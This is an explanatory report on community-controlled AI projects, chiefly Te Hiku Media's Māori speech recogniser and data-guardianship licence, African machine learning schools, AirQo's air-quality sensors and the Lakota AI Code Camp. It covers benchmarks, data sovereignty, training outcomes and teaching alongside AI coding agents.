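WER = (S + D + I) / N

One substitution and one deletion in 20 words give a rate of 2/20, or 10%. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words. Every mistake counts equally, however much it changes the meaning. The table shows three possible transcripts of a 20-word passage, two of which contain mistakes that Te Hiku's software made.

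| Mistakes in the transcript | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong word and one missing word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| "haka mua" instead of "whakamua" (forward) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| "kua" instead of "ko" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

Te Hiku's speech recogniser used to drop text when a second person started speaking. The language specialists made an hour-long test from radio news items with several voices, and the engineers joined recordings of different people to create more training data. The new model handled changes of speaker better and had a lower word error rate.

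Then the specialists read the transcripts. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", but the spelling does not change. Earlier models had handled this. The new model sometimes spelled the word as it was pronounced and split it in two, turning "whakamua" into "haka mua", which makes no sense. It had also begun to confuse "ko" and "kua", two words that can start a sentence.

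The team accepted the second mistake for the time being because either word could be grammatical. It refused to release the model until it had fixed the first, which garbled the speech of the tribes that own the station. The team suspected that the cause was 930 hours of English it had recently added to the training data, since in English an "h" sound normally goes with the letter "h". It added about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that mixed the two languages. This solved the problem and lowered the word error rate further.

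A team that looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty model. At Te Hiku, the people who noticed the fault could stop the release. Activists in the feminicide project also found failures that an accuracy score had missed, but they had to ask a university team for better models.

### A test written for other people

Te Hiku's staff also objected to FLEURS, the standard test for speech recognition in their language. This public benchmark contains recordings of people reading sentences aloud in many languages. The sentences come from English Wikipedia through FLoRes, the set of translations that Azime and colleagues blamed for Yoruba's low scores. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) assessed the Māori part as they would a student's work.

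They found beginners' mistakes, including wrong particles, misplaced macrons (the lines that mark long vowels) and sentences that followed English grammar. The translator had described heavy traffic as "taumaha", a word for something physically or emotionally heavy. There seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation, and some misread the sentences. The text mentioned Māori people four times, always about their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago.

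Such a test can count a correct transcription as an error. If a reader says the wrong word and the recogniser transcribes it faithfully, the transcript won't match the reference, which contains the word the reader should have said.

The team built its own benchmark, Te Taumata, from the archive and recent recordings.

| | FLEURS (Māori part) | Te Taumata |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 4 | 37 |
| Sentences | 1,211 | 4,835 |
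| Different sentences | 421 | 4,588 |
| Words | 30,794 | 89,277 |
| Different words | 2,033 | 6,402 |

Te Taumata has separate parts for different kinds of speech. The team considers "Native Sound" the most important. It has four speakers born before 1930 who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger native speakers, people who learned te reo later, New Zealand English, and speech that switches between the two languages. The mixed-language part has ten men and three women because it comes from community gatherings, where men do most of the talking. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours the Far North's dialect.

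On Te Hiku's own benchmark, the word error rate has fallen from 27% to 10% since the first version. The first model's 86% accuracy comes from a different test, so it can't be used to measure this improvement.

Duncan and colleagues also ran OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's MMS on Te Taumata. Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the large versions of Whisper and 1,000 million for MMS. The Whisper and MMS models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a Time magazine report that Te Hiku's recogniser was 92% accurate and outperformed similar attempts by major technology companies.

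Te Hiku's model also has an advantage on the Te Taumata benchmark because much of its training data comes from the same archive and region. This matters little if the aim is to transcribe the archive, but it matters more to a Māori speaker from the South Island who is choosing software. Te Hiku keeps the benchmark private to protect the community's data, so outsiders cannot check the results, but this also prevents companies from training their models on the answers.

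As the model improved on the oldest speakers, it became steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest that this is because FLEURS contains no speech like theirs. They may be right, given the faults they found, but the model could also be getting worse at formal speech read aloud. It also became slightly worse on younger native speakers and mixed speech. The team accepted this because the language community prioritizes the native sound. The decision disadvantages younger speakers and learners, who are the people most likely to use the software. Any developer would face a similar trade-off, but Te Hiku is at least accountable to the five tribes for its choice.

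### The guardianship licence

Māori data sovereignty rests on the idea that some data belong to a group as well as to individuals. For example, a recording of an elder may contain family history that her relatives and tribe also have a stake in. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, New Zealand's founding document, upholds Māori authority over their *taonga*, or treasures, and that many Māori now consider data to be *taonga*.

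Te Hiku describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than the owner. Its *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence requires anyone who uses the data to respect the people it came from and to pass any benefit back to them. Te Hiku has written versions of the licence for its different tools.

Other organisations may use the tools if their aims fit Māori customs and values. They must sign a legally binding agreement before connecting their own software to Papa Reo. Kukutai lists the forbidden uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) also lists discrimination. In 2022, Afed Limited, a Māori-led education company, was using Te Hiku's technology to build an app for practising pronunciation.

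Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, people who upload recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings. A school could transcribe its own lessons and decide who sees the results, but it could not use Kaituhi to build a dataset and train a new language model. This restriction stops a company from copying Te Hiku's recogniser cheaply, but taken literally, it also stops another tribe from doing so without Te Hiku's agreement. With Rongo, by contrast, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of what users record.

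Te Hiku has rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings, according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on Indigenous knowledge in academic writing. Duolingo, which makes language-learning apps, also angered Jones and Mahelona by seeking data from Māori speakers for a product it could then sell to Māori. Mahelona compared this to "taking our land and selling it back to us". He and Jones do not rule out working with technology companies, because te reo will reach everyone's phone only if Apple and Google support it. They wrote the licence partly to set the terms for such a deal.

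### Open data and the Māori reply

OpenAI released Whisper openly so that others could build applications and do further research with it. Like Masakhane, Te Hiku has relied on others' free software, first Mozilla's and later Nvidia's NeMo toolkit. If Te Hiku published its recordings, a student in Auckland could experiment without asking permission, other researchers could check its results, and companies might stop mispronouncing te reo. Scoop (2024) reported Jones's complaint that no proficient speakers had helped make the big companies' tools. A company could reply that good recordings would help and that Te Hiku will not release them.

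Birhane and colleagues worried that large companies would gain the most from Masakhane's open data and end up shaping the language. Te Hiku shares this worry. In the licence, it adds that colonisation held back Māori people's ability to develop and innovate, and that by opening their data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

Te Hiku can consistently use free software while withholding its recordings. Mozilla chose to give its code away, and using it takes nothing away from Mozilla. The elders spoke to their local station, and many have since died and can't be asked about a new use. The argument for withholding is weaker for the 200,000 sentences that volunteers read aloud in 2018, which contain no family history. But those volunteers were also promised a guardian for their recordings, and breaking that promise would make the next campaign much harder.

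Guardianship has drawbacks for Māori too. Te Hiku has to judge each request. Its small team cannot answer them all and puts Indigenous communities first, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022). Other Māori institutions have chosen to work with companies. In July 2026 the Māori Language Commission announced a collaboration with Google to improve how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names, according to Tukaki's *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (2026). That may improve the pronunciation drivers hear every day more than any app from Kaitāia would. Place names are already public, so the commission had less to lose than Te Hiku would by giving up its archive.

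### Whether a licence can stop web scraping

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). The te reo Māori audio is more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in ten days. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) asked where OpenAI got its Indigenous data and who gave it the right to use them.

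Te Hiku's licence could not have prevented this. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the Papa Reo agreement restrains a company that signs up for the service but not one that copies a Māori news programme from the web. The speaker or broadcaster would have to rely on copyright against that company. Copyright law allows some uses without permission, and Creative Commons states that its own licences do not apply to those uses. A guardianship licence would have the same limit. Whether the permitted uses include AI training depends on the country and the court.

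Copyright protects particular recordings and texts but does not give a people rights over its language. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, which leaves Māori communities as perhaps "the best line of defense".

Keeping the archive on Te Hiku's own servers and controlling access has probably protected it better than the licence has. This approach works for one organisation's recordings but cannot protect the whole language, because schools, broadcasters and ordinary speakers want people to find their Māori material online, and hiding it all from scrapers would also hide it from learners.

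Removing data afterwards is harder still. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents Indigenous languages in Canada, once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken without permission, according to *IKTRACE*. Deleting a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. In *Māori language governance & removal*, mmitchell, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposed that OpenAI retrain Whisper without Māori. Even if OpenAI had done so, people could have kept using copies of the old model they had already downloaded.

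The licence is still useful against companies that want Te Hiku's cooperation or care about their reputation. A New Zealand government lab uses it by default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, as Digital.govt.nz explains, and Mozilla was exploring something similar by 2022. Stopping companies that ignore the licence would take legislation. Before New Zealand's 2026 election, the Labour Party promised an Office of AI and protections for creators, according to *AI ON OUR TERMS* (Tukaki, 2026). Protections for individual creators would help a singer or an author more than a tribe with a collective claim.

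### A synthetic voice for one dialect

Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, worked on a smaller scale, building a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Keegan's region. Laurie Winkless described it in *IEEE Spectrum* in May 2026, in an article that Telkom University (2026) republished. By then ChatGPT could write fluent te reo, but in the standard form that schools teach. Keegan wanted young people to hear the language of their own area from a system that Māori controlled.

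Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the voice. She read from books for four and a half hours, then recorded sentences and rare words chosen by Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist. After cleaning the recordings, the team had seven hours and 45 minutes of speech, while developers usually recommend hundreds of hours.

The team supplied the model with the correspondence between Māori spelling and sounds, so it needed less data than if it had to learn this from the recordings. Accuracy matters because vowel length can change a word's meaning. For example, "keke" means cake, "kēkē" means armpit and "kekē" means to creak. Eng tried three open-source programs and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run offline on a local computer.

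The synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, which measures how closely a transcript of its speech matches the text it was supposed to read. This is not comparable with Te Hiku's 10%, which measures how well software transcribes human speech. Sixty-eight fluent speakers also listened to recordings of Katipa and of the synthetic voice and tried to tell them apart. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the voice was a very good but imperfect imitation. Some listeners were Katipa's relatives, which made the test harder for the voice to pass.

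Google paid for much of this through an unrestricted gift to Keegan, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). Google claimed no ownership, and the money let Keegan employ Eng and pay Katipa. The gift shows that a company can support Indigenous technology without taking the data. Keegan is grateful but does not think Māori can count on such gifts, because the people who care most about a language are its speakers.

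Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice belongs to Katipa. Keegan believes that in Māori terms it belongs to the group, because she inherited the language from her ancestors and has a duty to protect it for her grandchildren. He has not released the model publicly. In May 2026 he was discussing guardianship with the three tribes she belongs to, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa. Te Hiku's tribes owned the organisation before it built anything, whereas these three would take over a finished system from a university. They would decide who may use Katipa's voice and for what. Because they could allow uses she might not like, any agreement should also give her a say.

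They would also take on the upkeep. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, has donated a year of hosting and computing power. Eng now works for a toolmaker. Keegan has offered to help other tribes build voices of their own, and hopes each will eventually have a language model trained on its own people's speech.

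## Training programmes: African machine learning schools and the Lakota AI Code Camp

Te Hiku Media trained its staff and interns because it had an archive to transcribe. Other programmes train people first and let them choose what to work on. The Deep Learning Indaba and Data Science Africa teach machine learning to students and researchers from across Africa, and the Lakota AI Code Camp teaches it to high school students in South Dakota. Graduates might work on problems at home or join a company with other priorities, so a course gives a community more control only if its students later use their skills for that community.

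### Two African schools

Data Science Africa grew out of a 2013 summer school on a statistical method at Makerere University in Kampala, Uganda. According to VC4A's profile *DSA*, the organisers planned a similar event in Kenya but decided data science would be a more suitable subject. They held the event in Nyeri in 2015, with three days of teaching and two days of talks on African problems. The school still had that format when it returned to Kampala in July 2026.

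Data Science Africa says it was founded because students at African universities saw little of current machine learning and researchers had few places to present work on African problems. In its *DSA Founders' Quick-Fire Question and Answer*, one founder recalls that going to a conference used to mean travelling to Europe or the United States, with visa problems and an audience less interested in the same practical questions.

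Data Science Africa's 2025 school in Ibadan, Nigeria, drew 351 participants from more than 20 countries, according to the *DSA Activity Report 2025*. They practised image recognition and fraud detection, studied bias in language models, and learned to record changes to their code so that other people could repeat their experiments. The organisation also supports groups that work all year. After the Institute of Accountancy Arusha in Tanzania hosted the 2022 school, staff and students there formed a research group, which has received $8,000 to build a chatbot that answers farmers' questions in Swahili. A laboratory at Maseno University in Kenya has compiled about 500 hours of transcribed speech in five Kenyan languages.

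The Deep Learning Indaba, a larger programme, began in 2017 and takes its name from an isiZulu word for a meeting. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) describes its mission as enabling Africans to be "active shapers and owners" of AI. About 1,000 people attended the 2025 event in Kigali, Rwanda, up from just over 600 the year before. Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2026) lists 2,974 applicants and 390 travel grants. Tutorials covered large language models and the foundations of machine learning, and a mentoring scheme matched 135 pairs over the year. Masakhane and networks for computer vision, climate and health grew out of the Indaba's workshops.

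Few students can travel to another country for a week, so the Indaba also gives small grants to local events called IndabaX. Each national team proposes its own programme and budget. In 2025 the Indaba selected 47 countries, and 44 held an event. The other three did not because of organisational or funding problems. The average grant was $2,000, for a total of about $88,000. Some local events now also publish research. IndabaX Nigeria received 176 papers in 2026 and accepted 32, according to Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo (2026), in *Preface*.

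Volunteers run the Indaba, but companies, foundations and foreign governments pay for much of it. Its 38 funders and partners in 2025 included Google, Apple, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation. Each donor supplies less than 15% of the budget, so the Indaba could probably survive losing any one of them. Data Science Africa lists only seven funders for 2025, including Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and the chip designer Arm. With fewer funders, it would find it harder to turn one down.

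### Measuring the air in Kampala

*Makerere’s sensors bring air-quality Monitoring to African cities* (Tenywa, 2026) reports that Maria Namutebi, who lives in a small shelter in the Kawempe area of Kampala, can tell that the air is polluted before any monitor confirms it. The city government needs measurements to know where to act, but accurate instruments are too expensive to put in every neighbourhood. Researchers at Makerere University started AirQo in 2015 to build cheaper ones.

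AirQo's sensors measure fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres (PM2.5) or 10 micrometres (PM10) across. The weather can make cheap sensors read too high or too low, and AirQo researcher Sserunjogi points out that they also become less accurate with age. Adong, Bainomugisha and colleagues describe how to correct the readings in *Applying machine learning for large scale field calibration*. They place some cheap sensors beside an accurate reference monitor, then train a model to predict the monitor's reading from the cheap sensor's reading and the conditions at the time. The model can then correct sensors that have no reference monitor nearby.

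A simplified version of the model might estimate the true level as 5 + 0.8 × the sensor's reading − 0.1 × the percentage humidity. The table applies this formula to two invented readings, in micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air.

| | Humid morning | Dry afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap sensor | 60 | 40 |
| Humidity | 90% | 50% |
| Corrected reading | 44 | 32 |
| Reference monitor | 46 | 35 |

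Engineers often summarise such errors by squaring each one, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large errors extra weight. Here the result falls from √((14² + 5²)/2), or 10.5, to √((2² + 3²)/2), or 2.5. A low error beside one monitor in Kampala does not guarantee accurate readings in another city with different dust and weather. The Clean Air Fund page on this work describes periodic corrections based on local reference data, which many African cities lack.

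All four researchers who wrote the calibration paper worked at Makerere. They chose a problem in their own city and built both the sensors and the models, with money from a Belgian development programme, a British research council and Google's philanthropic arm. AirQo is as old as Data Science Africa's first event, so the training schools did not lead to its creation, but they have helped its researchers share what they know. The Indaba hosts Sserunjogi's poster on calibration, and AirQo taught a session on designing sensor hardware at the 2026 school in Kampala.

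AirQo's network had more than 80 monitors across Uganda by May 2022, according to Reuters' *Ugandan researchers develop low-cost air quality monitors* (2022). Kampala's city authority has since installed sensors near schools and uses the data to target its efforts to cut emissions (*AI monitors help Uganda tackle air pollution crisis*, 2025). AirQo now works in several African cities and in October 2026 was one of 15 finalists for the Earthshot Prize, an environmental award (Serugo, *Makerere's AirQo named Earthshot Prize finalist*, 2026). Uganda's environment authority is also adding about 30 high-grade monitors, which could give AirQo more places to check its low-cost sensors.

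This is an unusually complete path from a local problem to a system that a government uses. The path to cleaner air is less complete. Tenywa reports that the sensors have helped identify pollution hotspots and inform regulations, but that experts want effective enforcement. allAfrica's *NEMA Says Transport Sector Accounts for 60% of Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the environment authority attributes about 60% of the country's air pollution to transport, including dust from unpaved roads. Makerere's engineers control the technology, and the city decides what to do with the results. Namutebi can use AirQo's open data to support a complaint, but the data gives her no additional authority over the traffic.

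Most training projects are much smaller. In one Data Science Africa fellowship, researchers from Kenya and Uganda trained a model on about 1,300 recordings to recognise birds in a Kenyan wildlife conservancy. The model reached up to 98% accuracy. It is about five megabytes, small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. The team was still testing it in the field in 2025 and was unsure how well it would work elsewhere.

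### Three weeks in the Black Hills

At the Lakota AI Code Camp, high school students with little or no coding experience build a phone app in three weeks. Six Indigenous computing specialists and educators, three of them Lakota, founded the camp. One founder, Mason Grimshaw, grew up partly on the Rosebud reservation and first encountered computer programming at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

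Students at the camp, held at Black Hills State University in Spearfish, pay nothing for equipment, food or lodging. They also get a weekly stipend and help with travel, according to Delgado-Olson and Brown's *Building inclusive futures now*. The stipend matters to a teenager who would otherwise need a summer job. In 2023, students received laptops and phones so they could continue after the camp, Schafer reported for the Indigenous news organisation ICT.

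In the first week, students learn Python, a programming language, and enough data science to make predictions. The 2023 students predicted how much films would earn. At the weekend they hike in the Black Hills with the ethnobotanist Linda Black Elk, who teaches them about medicinal plants. They take photographs on the hike, then label them and train a model to recognise the plants.

They do this by transfer learning, which means adapting a model that somebody else has trained to a new task. An existing image model can already detect edges, shapes and textures, so the students need far fewer photographs than they would to train one from scratch. Their models sometimes confuse one grassy plant with another, and the teachers treat these mistakes as part of the lesson.

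In the last week the students build an app that recognises an object through a phone's camera and gives its Lakota name. A Lakota language teacher, Beverly Running Bear, helped the first group find the right words, according to the New Mexico Humanities Council's *Indigenous in AI* (2022). On the final day the students demonstrate their work to families and other community members.

The organisers choose the project and the tools, but the students keep the plant data. In CU Boulder's *Cracking the Code*, curriculum lead Ian Her Many Horses says, "Our organization does not claim ownership over that data." That gives the students more say over their data than participants had in most of the projects Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Some of the plant knowledge may also belong to families or to the Lakota as a people, so students might need their elders' advice before sharing it.

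#### When the camp began

Accounts differ on when the camp began. NBCU Academy's *How an AI Coding Camp Is Teaching Native Teens* says it was founded in 2021, and *Youth are Preserving an Indigenous Language Through AI* places a student called Niesha Marshall there that summer. The first camp ran from 10 to 30 July 2022, dates the New Mexico Humanities Council gave just after it ended. *The Lakota AI Code Camp*, by the organisers Running Wolf, Running Wolf and colleagues (2022), also describes the 2022 camp as their first. Schafer reported that in June 2023 both the camp and Marshall were in their second year. The founders may have started planning in 2021, which would explain the earlier date.

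#### From campers to language researchers

Grimshaw proposed the camp to friends who were trying to build AI for Indigenous languages. "You need researchers, but they don't exist," he told them, and offered to train some. The friends' research initiative, First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR), aims to teach software to recognise Indigenous languages. Language researchers visited the 2023 camp to explain their work. Grimshaw hopes the research will first produce a pronunciation guide and, much later, software that learners can talk to when no elder is available. Only about 2,200 people still speak Lakota as a first language, according to NBCU Academy.

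For now, the camp contributes to this research mainly by training people. An app that names a chair does not recognise speech, and a speech recogniser needs many hours of recordings, as Te Hiku found. But the students learn to collect examples, label them and train a model, which are the same steps needed to build a speech recogniser, on a smaller scale. It will take years to find out how many become researchers, since the youngest student in 2023 had just finished eighth grade and would normally finish college around 2031.

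The camp was still running in June 2025, and Starks (2025) presented an update, *Lakota AI Code Camp*, at a major machine learning conference that December. Her Many Horses and colleagues have also started training Indigenous teachers, who could teach the lessons during the school year. The directors want more local funding, since the first two camps relied on a foundation and Meta.

Danielle Boyer, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, teaches similar skills with a robot. *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (Mills, 2026) reports that Boyer, through a non-profit, has mentored hundreds of Native American children as they built SkoBots, small talking robots that sit on the shoulder. When a child asks a SkoBot for the word for "bear", it recognises the question and plays a recording of a person saying *makwa*. It cannot hold a conversation,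 but it also cannot make up words, which Boyer has seen ChatGPT do in her language. Boyer does not want communities to give sacred knowledge to companies that would use it to improve their models.

### What happens to the people they train

Attendance figures measure how many people a programme reached, but not what changed for them, and even the counts can be unreliable. Data Science Africa says 1,757 people entered its 2025 hackathon, but its *A Decade of Impact* gives the same number as total attendance at 13 events over ten years, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

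The Indaba says its greatest value lies in people's confidence, careers and leadership, but acknowledges that it had not systematically collected evidence of these effects. Attendees it surveyed rated the event 4.5 out of 5 for helping them form ideas about future study or work, which measures their plans rather than what they later did. The Indaba cites the shares of attendees who were teachers, research fellows or junior academics as evidence of a growing group of leaders, but many of them may have had those jobs before they came.

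The Lakota camp has no tests or quizzes because its teachers want students to feel free to fail. That is sensible for a summer camp, but it means the finished apps are the main evidence of what students learned.

#### Jobs and emigration

For its tenth anniversary, Data Science Africa published profiles of ten people in Data Science Africa's *10 at 10*. They worked or studied in these places:

| Place of work or study | People |
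|---|---|
| Universities in Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia | 3 |
| Google's research teams in Africa | 2 |
| Microsoft in the United States | 1 |
| University or research centre in the United States or Germany | 2 |
| A data company and an international policy organisation | 2 |

The organisation chose these people as success stories, and three of them sit on its board, so the table is poor evidence about the typical student. It illustrates two worries about training: that graduates will leave and that large companies will hire them. None of the programmes reports how many of its students have emigrated. Starting a doctorate in the United States is a success for the former students who do so, and the founders of Data Science Africa count it as one.

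Some people who move abroad continue to contribute. Tejumade Afonja first applied to Data Science Africa in 2017 while finishing an engineering degree in Lagos, and later moved to Germany for doctoral research. In 2025 Afonja was one of the three general chairs of the Deep Learning Indaba. Ciira Maina, who chairs Data Science Africa, thinks African countries should train more people and strengthen local institutions rather than restrict movement. This approach is reasonable for the continent as a whole, but it does little to help a project that has just lost its only engineer.

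People can also work for a large company without leaving home. Emmanuel Brempong had heard in Ghana that anyone who wanted to work in AI had to go abroad. After presenting a project on cocoa diseases at a Data Science Africa event in Accra in 2019, Brempong found mentors at Google and now works for the company in Ghana, predicting rainfall in places without radar. Farmers may benefit greatly from these predictions, but Google decides whether the work continues.

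#### Papers and projects

Publications are better evidence of independence, because researchers who publish their own work can help decide what their field studies. The Indaba's first formal proceedings, in 2025, contained 19 papers, many of them on African languages. Cynthia Amol of Maseno University won the Indaba's prize for master's students that year with a thesis on detecting political misinformation in mixed Swahili and English. A Data Science Africa fellowship then let Amol work on speech recognition for Kenyan languages. Amol was already doing good research before receiving the prize and the fellowship, however, so they do not show that either school made Amol a researcher.

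Getting from a paper or prototype to a working service is harder. Data Science Africa's hackathon had 431 teams, and participants said they lacked good data, computing power and mentors, and saw gaps in support for deploying and maintaining their systems. AirQo got through this stage with support from a university, public funders and a city authority.

None of the three main programmes compares its students with similar people who did not attend. People who apply to a machine learning school are already ambitious, and many would have found jobs or written papers without it. The Indaba has begun planning surveys of former participants up to a year after the event, but these will have the same weakness if they include only people who got in. With nearly 3,000 applicants in 2025, the organisers could fix this fairly cheaply by following those who only just won a place and those who only just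 missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference a few years later would be good evidence that the school helped.

The most direct evidence of growing control is that participants have begun to run and teach the schools themselves. A team from Tanzania attended Data Science Africa in 2016 and hosted it in 2017, and a Nigerian team that attended in 2017 hosted it in 2018. Students and early-career researchers ran the whole 2024 event in Kenya, where one founder noticed that most attendees did not know who the founders were. In South Dakota, a former camper, Tatanka Hahin Zephier, now helps teach the classes. These people have learned to run an institution, a skill communities need as much as they need engineers. Most of them are still students and academics, though, so the concern that training empowers an elite remains.

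### What to teach now that AI writes code

AI agents write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and a beginner can now quickly get a working program by describing it in ordinary language. Some courses have started to adapt. A 2025 camp in South Dakota taught teenagers the statistical language R and how to direct ChatGPT to write code for web pages, according to South Dakota State University's *Data science campers crunch numbers, twist balloons* (2025).

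If software can write the program, a community's members can spend more of their time on decisions that need local knowledge or authority, such as which problem to work on, whether the data represent it, what counts as a good result, and how the system may be used. The Lakota students' app needed people who knew the plants and the Lakota words. An AI agent could write the code, but the right to decide who may see a photograph of a medicinal plant would remain with the community.

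Judging a test is one skill that remains useful when students work with AI agents. Suppose a student asks an agent to correct the readings from a new air sensor and report the remaining error. The agent splits the readings at random, so the model is trained on readings from 10:00 and 10:10 and tested on the one from 10:05. Air quality usually changes little in five minutes, so the model does very well. The city will use the model in months and neighbourhoods that are not in the training data, so a better test would hold back a whole month or a whole site. A good agent may suggest this itself, but the student needs to know enough to ask for it. The student also has to decide which neighbourhoods to include and how large an error people there can accept.

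The African schools are adding these subjects without dropping the older ones. Data Science Africa's *DSA 2026 Summer School Schedule* includes Python and the basics of machine learning for everyone, followed by sessions on evaluating AI tools, on agents and on governance. Brand Times' *Deep Learning Indaba 2026* reports that the Indaba's programme for August 2026 listed advanced programming alongside intellectual property law and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. Keeping some programming makes sense, because people who have written their own programs and seen them fail will probably find it easier to spot mistakes in an agent's work. But none of these programmes has tested whether students taught this way make better decisions than those who learn only to direct an agent.

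Agents could also strengthen a community's position. A patients' association that cannot afford an engineer might analyse clinic records itself with an agent, if it had lawful access. If a project's only engineer emigrated, someone with less training could maintain the software with an agent's help.

#### Depending on someone else's model

One objection is that this replaces dependence on outside engineers with dependence on a company's model. The company may see whatever data people give it. It can also raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it from a country, and a community that has stopped teaching programming would then have no easy way to carry on.

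Companies already influence what African developers learn and use. In 2025, Data Science Africa and Meta ran a grant programme that required applicants to use Meta's Llama 3.3 language model. Data Science Africa's reviewers selected ten finalists from 1,299 applications, and Meta chose the five winners. Data Science Africa also helps deliver a Google DeepMind curriculum. Google sponsored the 2026 Indaba and its researchers led tutorials there, according to Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026*. Even if the teaching is excellent, students who learn on one company's tools are likely to keep using them.

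Maina is less worried and argues that AI needs "a healthy ecosystem, not a single colossal organism", in which large companies have a place alongside universities and public computing centres. The Deep Learning Indaba chose "Sovereign Intelligence" as its 2026 theme, which it defines as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems. The two positions are compatible as long as people have alternatives to relying on large companies. Developers can download Llama and run it on their own machines, so a grant winner could continue without Meta's servers, but a team that rents a model over the internet cannot use it without the provider's servers.

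Communities can reduce the risk by keeping essential systems small. The bird recogniser runs on a cheap computer in a nature reserve, and a SkoBot needs only recordings and enough software to recognise a question. Neither can do what a large language model can, but their owners can keep them running if a company changes its terms. A training programme could let students build a system with an agent and then ask them to repair it without one, so they would learn how much of it they could keep running if they lost access to the agent.
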